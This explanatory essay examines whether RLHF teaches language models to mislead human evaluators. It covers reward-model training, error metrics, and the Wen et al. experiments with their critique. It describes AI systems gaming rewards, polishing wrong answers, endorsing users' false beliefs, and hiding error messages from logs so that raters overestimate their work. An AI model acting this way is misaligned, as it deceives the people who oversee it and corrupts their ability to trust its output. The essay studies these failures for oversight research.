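# Evidence that training on human feedback makes evaluators accept more wrong AI answers

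## How human ratings train a model and how evaluators' mistakes are counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. These people make mistakes, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that the training can make those mistakes more frequent. Evaluators with a few minutes per item accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained with RLHF, although its accuracy had barely improved. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think faults in the training code produced much of the measured effect. When they corrected one of the experiment's settings,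 the model became more accurate. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

Much of this dispute turns on what a rating does during training, and on which of several error rates one looks at.

### From ratings to a trained model

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant named InstructGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) followed much the same training sequence, which they describe as similar to ChatGPT's.

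The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write examples of good responses. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model follows instructions passably, and the later steps adjust it. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy.

Judging responses is usually quicker than writing good ones, and RLHF makes use of that difference. So in the next step, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written responses for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each comparison records which response a contractor preferred, not whether either is right.

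A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For a pair in which the contractor preferred response y_w to response y_l, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over all pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If both responses have the same score, the predicted chance that the contractor prefers y_w is 50%; if y_w leads by one point it is 73%, and by two points 88%. The loss falls whenever the preferred response gets the higher score, whatever the reason for the preference. A contractor who prefers a well-phrased mistake to a clumsy correct answer pushes the reward model towards scoring well-phrased mistakes higher, and nothing in the formula can flag the error.

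Reinforcement learning proper is the last step. Ouyang and colleagues used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy in small, limited steps so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity it tries to maximise is, in its basic form,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

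Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the response, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave it, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises the policy for drifting towards responses that the supervised model would hardly ever have written. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, where a policy finds responses that score well for bad reasons. The penalty holds back good changes in the policy's behaviour as much as bad changes of the same size.

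Only the reward model scores responses during this last step. Developers can collect ratings of the new policy's responses and train a new reward model on them, but most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were of responses from the supervised models. Its reward model therefore scored a kind of text that contractors had ranked less often.

The procedure worked well when judged by human ratings. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where a response should stay within a given text, such as summaries, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. This drop is probably real, because the contractors could check the responses against the text. But they also counted the fabrications, so any that were convincing enough to fool them would have looked like an improvement in these figures.

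### Three rewards that can come apart

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. True correctness, R*, is whether an output is right. Researchers measure it with a gold label, a reference verdict from experts without a time limit or, for code, from a full set of tests. The human rating, R_human, is an evaluator's judgement of the output, usually made alone and in limited time. The training reward, R_train, is the signal that PPO maximises. It is usually the reward model's score, but a developer can also use an automatic check that imitates what evaluators do and takes little compute.

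R_human differs from R* because people overlook subtle errors, take shortcuts, and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, long or flattering. McAleese and colleagues trained critics, models that write comments pointing out errors in another model's output. The critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless".

Rating instructions can also lead evaluators to reward something other than what developers want. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when rating responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers "really care about". A contractor who followed the training instructions could therefore have rewarded a helpful-looking response over a more truthful one. The contractors also hadn't written the prompts, so they had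 to guess what the people who wrote them wanted.

Agreement between raters is a weak measure of how good R_human is. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If each pair had one truly better response, then one of the two contractors was mistaken in every disagreement, and the average contractor was wrong on at least 13.7% of pairs. The error rate could be higher, because contractors who make the same mistake are counted as agreeing. Shared mistakes are also the ones a reward model can learn most easily, since they form a consistent pattern in its data.

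R_train differs from R_human because the reward model is an imperfect predictor. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the remaining one. The models predicted 69.6% of the preferences of contractors whose ratings were not used in training, against 72.4% for those whose ratings were. That accuracy is close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other, so the reward model predicted a contractor's preferences nearly as well as another contractor would have. However, the figure is an average over ordinary responses, and PPO moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses the reward model overrates.

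Reward hacking occurs when training raises R_train without improving what the reward should measure, or while making it worse. People can often see the failure at once. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model that was trained on ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, and ended up writing barely readable summaries. Its R_train rose, but any reader would have rejected the summaries. The case in dispute is harder to notice. If the reward model shares the evaluators' weaknesses, a policy that exploits the reward model may also mislead the evaluators, and then R_train and R_human rise together while R* stays the same. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry ("U-Sophistry") because the model becomes better at misleading evaluators although its developers did nothing to induce it.

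### Counting the mistakes

Researchers test for unintended sophistry by collecting evaluators' verdicts on outputs from before and after training and comparing those verdicts with the gold labels. An evaluator can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, and these two errors affect the usual measures differently.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | outputs that evaluators judge correct | all outputs |
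| False positive rate | wrong outputs that evaluators judge correct | wrong outputs |
| Evaluation error rate | outputs on which the verdict differs from the gold label | all outputs |
| Accepted-error share | wrong outputs that evaluators judge correct | all outputs |

The false positive rate and the accepted-error share count the same outputs and divide by different totals. The share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of outputs that are wrong. It tells a person who relies on human review how much bad material gets through, whereas the false positive rate describes how well wrong outputs pass for right ones. Wen and colleagues report the approval rate, the evaluation error rate and the false positive rate, but not the accepted-error share. (Their formulas for the two error measures have R_train where the wording calls for R_human.)

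A change in any of these rates can be expressed in percentage points or as a percentage of the original rate. In one setting, the false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, which the paper's abstract gives as an increase of "24.1%". That figure is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 59% (24.1 / 41.0). From here on, differences between rates are in percentage points.

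### One example with 200 answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 100 wrong. Of these errors, 60 are obvious and 40 are subtle. Evaluators accept 6 of the obvious errors (10%) and 24 of the subtle ones (60%), for a total of 30. The false positive rate is 30 out of the 100 wrong answers, or 30%, and the accepted-error share is 30 out of all 200 answers, or 15%.

Training the model could then have one of two hypothetical results. In case A, it corrects 50 of the conspicuous errors and changes nothing else. In case B, it corrects no errors but makes 40 of the conspicuous ones subtle. The example also assumes that evaluators always accept 80% of the correct answers, so that the other two measures can be calculated.

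| | Before training | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Conspicuous errors | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Errors that evaluators accept | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Accepted-error share | 15% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Approval rate | 55% | 72.5% | 65% |
| Evaluation error rate | 25% | 27.5% | 35% |

The false positive rate rises by 20 points in both cases. In case A, it rises because the model has improved and no longer makes the errors that are easy to spot. Evaluators accept a larger share of the harder errors that remain, but fewer wrong answers in total. In case B, the model is no more accurate than before, and evaluators accept 50 wrong answers, up from 30. The false positive rate alone does not distinguish the two cases.

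The evaluation error rate can also mislead, since it rises slightly even in case A. The model gives 50 more correct answers in that case, and because evaluators reject a fifth of all correct answers, they wrongly reject 30 instead of 20. Approval should therefore be read alongside correctness. Approval rises by 17.5 points in case A and 10 points in case B, while correctness rises by 25 points in case A and doesn't change in case B.

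A matched comparison, which Wen and colleagues used, separates the cases more directly. It computes the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In case A there are 50 such questions, with the same 10 conspicuous and 40 subtle errors both times. Evaluators accept 25 of these wrong answers before training and 25 afterwards, so the rate stays at 50%. In case B the comparison includes all 100 errors, and the rate rises from 30% to 50%. Correcting easy errors therefore cannot by itself raise this rate.

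The matched rate leaves out every question that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards. Suppose training turned 20 correct answers into subtle errors, changed nothing else, and evaluators accepted 12 of those errors. The accepted-error share would rise from 15% to 21%, but the matched rate would stay at 30%. The correctness figure would show the damage. The matched questions are also harder than average for the model, so the false positive rate on them is not a substitute for the rate on everything the model writes.

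How much a matched rise means also depends on the task. If a question has only two possible answers, a model that is wrong twice has chosen the same wrong answer, so only its argument for that answer can have changed. In programming, a program that fails every test and a program that fails on one rare input are both wrong by the gold label, but evaluators will accept the nearly correct one more often, for good reason. A rise on matched programming problems could in principle come from programs that are closer to working, so one also has to check how badly they fail.

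Evaluators may also have become more willing to accept answers, whether correct or wrong. If their acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers rise by the same number of percentage points, and there are equally many of each, the false positive rate rises but the evaluation error rate stays the same. If the false positive rate and the evaluation error rate both rise while the proportion of correct answers stays the same, evaluators have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

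### Where human ratings enter training now

InstructGPT is four years old, and laboratories now combine human ratings with other signals in proportions they seldom publish. Anthropic still pays people to compare outputs. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), as ConductAtlas quotes it, describes paid workers helping with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Contractors also still score ChatGPT's replies for sycophancy and other qualities, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays September 2026 reporting by 404 Media. According to an internal document, some projects had more than 10,000 people. Some contractors had let an AI system do their work, and one who had worked for several firms admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst output on purpose, so R_human can differ from R*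 for reasons other than limited skill. Ratings by such paid workers are annotator feedback, as opposed to user feedback, which consists of approval signals from people using a product. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex among the data the company may train on, along with material from vendors and experienced professionals. It has no entry for ratings, reward models or graders, which leaves open whether users' approval serves as a reward.

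Tests and automatic graders have taken over part of the work of human raters, though there is little evidence on how much. Scale AI, which supplies training data to laboratories, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of this takes place in simulated environments, such as a copy of a banking website, where completing the task can serve as the reward. This is the company's account of its own business, and people may still do some of the scoring. OpenAI lists changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra, which would cover both human and automatic graders. For work that no test can settle, developers can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and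 have an AI judge score each output against it. R_train then no longer comes from a human rating of each output, but it can still differ from R*. Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, reported in September 2026 that the judge's scores can keep rising while true quality declines. In a Meta study described in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), AI judges preferred model-written sections of scientific papers to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, and a judge with a standard rubric scored the model's version higher every time. Meta then trained a model against graders that it had adjusted to favour expert writing, and reported large gains. The human evidence for those gains consists of 38 judgements, 18 of them by authors rating sections of their own papers.

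## Why training on fallible ratings could favour convincing mistakes

There are reasons to expect unintended sophistry even before looking at an experiment. The argument has five premises:

1. Raters make systematic mistakes: they approve some kinds of wrong answer more readily than others.
2. The reward model learns these mistakes together with the raters' sound judgements.
3. During reinforcement learning, the policy can find outputs that exploit the mistakes.
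4. Exploiting them is easier than being right.
5. Outputs that fool the reward model also fool people.

There is good evidence that reward models have biases and that policies exploit them. Whether exploiting these biases is easier than answering correctly depends on the task, and finding out whether the resulting answers fool people requires having people judge them.

### Random and systematic mistakes

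Mistakes in the ratings do not by themselves reward misleading answers. Leave the reward model aside for now and take the rating itself as the reward. Suppose a rater always knows whether an answer is right but gives the opposite verdict 20% of the time, whatever the answer looks like. Right answers then get approval 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. A policy that is right with probability p earns an average reward of

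0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The result depends only on p, so the policy gains nothing from a confident tone or a longer answer and can raise its reward only by being right more often. The flipped verdicts shrink the difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.6, so developers need more ratings to detect it. But as long as fewer than half the verdicts flip, right answers still earn more reward on average.

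Now suppose that raters approve right answers 90% of the time, polished wrong answers 70% of the time and plain wrong answers 30% of the time. Polish is anything that makes a wrong answer look right, such as an orderly argument or an impressive citation. The policy starts out guessing between two options.

| Policy | Right answers | Average reward | False positive rate | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
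| Guesses, plain | 50% | 0.60 | 30% | 15% |
| Guesses, polished | 50% | 0.80 | 70% | 35% |
| More accurate, plain | 80% | 0.78 | 30% | 6% |
| More accurate, polished | 80% | 0.86 | 70% | 14% |

Polish alone adds 0.20 to the reward, slightly more than a 30-point improvement in accuracy does. A plain policy would have to be right on more than 83% of questions to get a higher reward than the polished guesser. The ratings still reward accuracy, and the policy with the highest reward is both accurate and polished. But once a policy has learned to polish, the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the same 30-point improvement adds only 0.06 instead of 0.18.

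These numbers are invented, on the assumption that polish doesn't affect how often raters approve right answers. If polish raised approval of right answers too, it would raise overall approval even more, but the gap between approval of right and wrong answers would shrink less. Real raters tend to favour assertive, long or flattering answers, so at least some of their mistakes are systematic.

### From ratings to the reward model

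The reward model learns whatever raters prefer, mistakes included. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but systematic ones don't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the effect of random mistakes. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the ratings, and much smaller reward models were trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one version, added noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The best quality achievable by optimising against the small models still grew with the number of comparisons, along much the same curve as without the noise. The noise reversed close comparisons more often than clear ones, so the error rate was not quite flat as in the example above, and the experiment used no human preferences.

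For systematic mistakes, the closest formal work concerns sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. They prove that the reward model then scores agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones if and only if raters lean towards agreement. They measure this lean by averaging, over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one.

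This average can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing response in most pairs. Suppose 60% of raters prefer it in each of nine pairs, but only 1% prefer it in a tenth, where it is absurd. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model favours correction. Raters who firmly reject blatant falsehoods can thus offset many mild preferences for flattery, but raters do not firmly reject subtle falsehoods.

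Shapira and colleagues then tested existing reward models for a bias towards agreeing with users' mistakes. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a language model write 64 responses endorsing it and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the bias was common, but the corrections scored higher on most prompts. Because the researchers tested reward models that were already trained, they could not tell how much of the bias came from raters and how much from the reward models' own errors.

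### Whether the policy finds the errors

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when this can happen to a proxy, a reward used in place of the true one. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. The ratings in the table above are hackable because they give the polished guesser 0.80 and the plain policy with 80% accuracy 0.78, even though the guesser is right less often. With random flips, no pair is ranked the wrong way round, because the average reward always rises with accuracy.

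Skalse and colleagues prove that safe proxies are very rare when policies can vary continuously, for example by taking an action 60% of the time instead of 59%. A safe proxy must then either give every policy the same score or rank them exactly as the true reward does. In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is safe if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone. But if the robot can also clean the attic 60% of the time, the proxy ranks that above always cleaning the kitchen, which earns more true reward.

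Language models sample text from probabilities, so they can vary in this continuous way, but the proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. It also doesn't show how often training will produce the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens in practice, using GPT-3 models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised policies against the smaller models using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while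 the true score rose to a peak and then fell.

Gao and colleagues found formulas for these curves. They use d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in PPO's penalty term and describes how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

best-of-n sampling: true score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly it wears off. With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true score. A penalty on drift had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

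Random error cannot explain the fall if it is independent of the true score and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each additional point of the reward model's score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The effect of an error depends on whether it favours particular outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of harmless error, in which adding the same constant to every score makes them all wrong but leaves their ranking unchanged. Under some conditions, true quality improves throughout or declines from the start instead of rising and then falling.

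*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. Aouad and colleagues found that the highest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, 500 times as many comparisons raise the gain by only about 40%. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each further round helps less.

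Gao's curves show R_train diverging from R_human, with a large reward model standing in for the human. They cannot show R_human diverging from R*, because the setup treats the large model's scores as correct. If a policy had learned to fool that model, the curve would have shown an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Similarly, new ratings from the same people can correct a reward model that misjudges their preferences, but those ratings will contain the same human mistakes as before.

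Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimising for a reward model's scores pushes responses towards that model's bias. They split their prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-n sampling. As n grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

### Whether being convincing is easier than being right

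In the polishing example, a right answer earns more than any wrong one. A policy that can find right answers should therefore give them, and the incentive to polish mistakes matters most where it cannot. The objective that PPO maximises has a known ideal solution, which makes this more precise:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the rewards are the approval rates from the example and β is 0.2, the probability of a right answer relative to a plainly wrong one rises about 20 times (e^(0.6/0.2)), and that of a polished wrong answer rises 7.4 times (e^(0.4/0.2)). Suppose that, for each of four questions, 10% of the supervised model's responses are polished and wrong, and the rest are either right or plainly wrong.

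| Right before training | Right after | Polished and wrong before | Polished and wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 7% |
| 10% | 57% | 10% | 21% |
| 2% | 20% | 10% | 37% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 45% |

On the question the supervised model got right half the time, training makes polished mistakes slightly rarer and plain mistakes much rarer. The false positive rate therefore rises from 38% to 56%, even though the accepted-error share falls from 19% to 6%. Where the supervised model was never right, polished mistakes make up nearly half of all responses after training. The argument thus predicts that misleading output is most likely on questions where the policy cannot find the right answer.

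Shapira and colleagues' analysis supports the same conclusion. In it, the change in how often a policy endorses a false belief is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it did so before training. Training therefore has little to amplify if the supervised model knows the answer and almost never endorses the belief. However, a large enough reward can still amplify a rare error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case in which a bad output makes up 2% of responses. Reward and quality are correlated in ordinary samples, but strong optimisation moves the policy towards the bad output.

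The table overstates accuracy because it treats each question separately, as if the policy could memorise every answer. On a new question, the policy can use only what carries over from training. A confident style carries over easily, even to questions the policy cannot answer. A policy that guesses between two options may be right half the time without being able to tell which guesses are right.

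How much easier it is for a model to learn polish than correctness depends on the task and the reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model for legal questions was trained on an imperfect proxy reward. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong after training and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 points. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy was already falling within the first 45 of 476 training steps, while the reward rose. This supports the premise for one reward, but the reported results include no human judgements, so they don't show whether the new style convinced anyone. By contrast, in the replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the policy became more accurate once they had corrected a setting.

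### Raters who see only part of the work

Some mistakes arise because raters cannot see everything a policy did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only an observation of each run, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between what happened and what the rater saw. If comparisons are unlimited and the same events always produce the same observation, it favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater.

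Lang and colleagues prove what follows if this policy is not truly optimal and no truly optimal policy looks as good. Compared with a truly optimal policy, it must do at least one of two things:

- *Deceptive inflation:* it looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates its work by more on average.
- *Overjustification:* it gives up real value, and the rater underestimates its work by less on average.

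They illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. If the log has no message about a package, the rater may suspect a hidden failure or assume the agent never tried to install it. If the suspicion is weak enough, hiding errors gets the highest training reward. In simulations with an artificial rater, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. Too much suspicion can also do harm. In another example, successful installations leave no message by default, and a distrustful rater leads the agent to produce long logs the rater would prefer not to read.

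The theorem does not guarantee convincing mistakes, because a policy that only overjustifies misleads nobody. The theorem also describes fully optimised policies and raters who lack information. An evaluator who has the whole answer but no time to check it is in a similar position to those raters, although the model does not represent time limits directly.

Telling the learning algorithm what the rater can see helps only partly. When Lang and colleagues gave it the rater's exact beliefs, it found the optimal policy in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the algorithm could not learn from any number of ratings how the rater values these two outcomes separately.

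### Fooling a reward model and fooling a person

A policy can exploit its reward model very effectively without misleading anyone. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model whose responses were turned into gibberish by swapping every token (a word or part of a word) for another according to a fixed rule. The training reward was the score a reward model gave the gibberish. Their main target was a public reward model that had come first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge responses. It gave answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 an average score of 17.5. After training, the gibberish averaged 43.8 under one of the two rules they tried, and all 800 samples scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

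The reward model overrated particular patterns that optimisation had found, not gibberish in general. Random strings averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5, and the scrambled responses beat it only about 1% of the time before training. Zhang and colleagues did not test human readers, but their samples consist of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages, which an attentive rater would be very unlikely to approve.

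A reward model thus has errors it learned from raters and errors of its own. A policy can raise its reward by exploiting either kind, but only errors that people share can lead to unintended sophistry.

Ordinary RLHF is unlikely to end in gibberish, because it penalises drift from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues switched this penalty off and used the token swaps to search beyond normal language. With the penalty in place, high-scoring text should mostly be fluent, and the reward model's weaknesses on fluent text may overlap more with people's. Only experiments with human evaluators can show how much they overlap.

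## The 2024 experiment on question answering and code

Wen and colleagues used human evaluators to test for this overlap and presented the results at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

Other researchers had already deliberately produced misleading models. According to Wen and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to deceive people subtly, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned one to write vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared, and Denison and colleagues used rewards they had designed to be exploited. Wen's group calls such behaviour intended sophistry. It shows that a model can mislead people if someone sets it up to do so, but ordinary training may not have that effect.

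A model's behavior counts as unintended sophistry only if a developer could have chosen the reward, training data and prompt in good faith, and the outputs mislead people, not just a reward model. A well-known game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to hit the same target repeatedly meets only the first condition, because anyone watching can see what went wrong.

### Two tasks with known answers

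Both tasks come from public benchmarks that supply the gold labels. QuALITY tests reading comprehension. Each question is about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and has four possible answers, and three to five people with no time limit decided which was right. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Only the choice counts towards correctness, so a model that guesses is right half the time.

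APPS is a set of contest-style programming problems. Each problem comes with a reference solution and an average of 34 unit tests. Each test runs a program on a given input and compares its output with the expected output. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Wen and colleagues used a different 7-billion-parameter base model for each task. They fine-tuned Llama 2 for question answering on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier debate experiment, and DeepSeek-Coder for programming on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then used PPO to train Llama 2 on 8,525 questions and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,165 programming problems.

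The starting models were about 52% accurate on the questions and 35% on the coding tasks, according to a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in ICLR Blogposts. They also found that the training code had cut most stories so short that the questions couldn't be answered from them, which left the question-answering model close to guessing. A model in that position has the most to gain from making its wrong answers more convincing.

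### Three training rewards

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with its own reward model. The first reward model was task-specific and learned from people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions, with arguments written by humans or GPT-4. These verdicts came from an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues, who gave their evaluators no time limit and told them to do their best.

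The second reward model was a general one trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' responses. Developers widely accept Arena ratings as a measure of quality, so this setting is the closest of the three to ordinary preference training.

For code, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues simulated the raters. In a pilot study, they found that evaluators often judged a program by writing a few simple tests for it, 2.4 on average, without large numbers or complicated strings. So they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. They counted a test as simpler if more of the starting model's programs passed it. The reinforcement learning for code used no human ratings, so it counts as RLHF only in the sense that its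 reward imitates what raters do.

The reward imitated evaluators' verdicts fairly closely. Its correlation with them was 0.59, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Different evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so whether a program passed two easy tests predicted an evaluator's verdict better than whether it worked did.

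Still, the simulated rater differs from a real one in ways that matter for the results. It does not read the code, so a program's layout cannot directly affect the reward. People both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones, but the simulated rater never rejects a correct program, because a program that passes every test also passes the two simplest.

The code experiment's reward was modelled on the evaluators' blind spots, so the experiment is arguably closer to intended sophistry than Wen and colleagues allow. But a developer who trained on a few easy tests to save effort would end up with much the same reward without meaning to mislead anyone.

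### The evaluators and what they saw

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, for the question-answering task. For the coding task they hired 20 people with Python experience, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. Everyone judged ten practice items first. The researchers then dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and programmers who submitted assessments in the style of ChatGPT or wrote careless tests. That left 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and 10 programmers. Since the screening removed the most credulous people, an unscreened group would probably have made more mistakes.

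Readers saw the question, both answers, the full passage, and the model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading a passage of that length at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so they had to search the text for the relevant part. Programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own inputs, but the interface blocked copying so they couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT.

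Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. A rating of 50% therefore counted as a rejection, so wrong answers that left evaluators undecided did not raise the false positive rate.

Correct verdicts earned more money. Readers got $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. The scale for programmers also depended on confidence:

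| Programmer's verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence levels as real probabilities. Their warning is justified, because a programmer who thinks a verdict is 60% likely to be right can expect $5.80 for claiming certainty (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1) and only $3.20 for claiming 75% confidence. Anyone who wanted to earn the most would always have claimed certainty, though programmers still had a good financial reason to get the verdict itself right.

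For each dataset, the researchers selected 250 questions and had people judge both models' outputs. On 200 of these questions, the models were both right or both wrong, with the number of both-right and both-wrong questions balanced. On the other 50, only one model was right. The researchers weighted the verdicts to reflect how common each kind of question was. They assigned questions at random, never showed anyone the same question twice, and did not tell evaluators which model had produced each output.

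### More approval for the same accuracy

In all three settings, evaluators approved more outputs after training and made more mistakes. Correctness barely changed. The false positive rates in the table are matched rates, from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. (The misprinted formulas for these measures don't affect the numbers, since Wen and colleagues state that the main results use only real people's verdicts.)

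| Task and training reward | Change in approval rate | Evaluation error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Code, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

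The false positive rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. If the 200 matched questions were split evenly, each of these rates is based on about 100 wrong outputs. The difference between two such rates would then have a standard error of about 7 points, so all three rises are larger than one would expect from sampling noise.

One can also work out from these figures how the accepted-error share changed. The sum of the approval rate and the evaluation error rate counts each approved wrong output twice and each right output once, whether or not evaluators approved it:

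approval rate + evaluation error rate = 2 × accepted-error share + correctness

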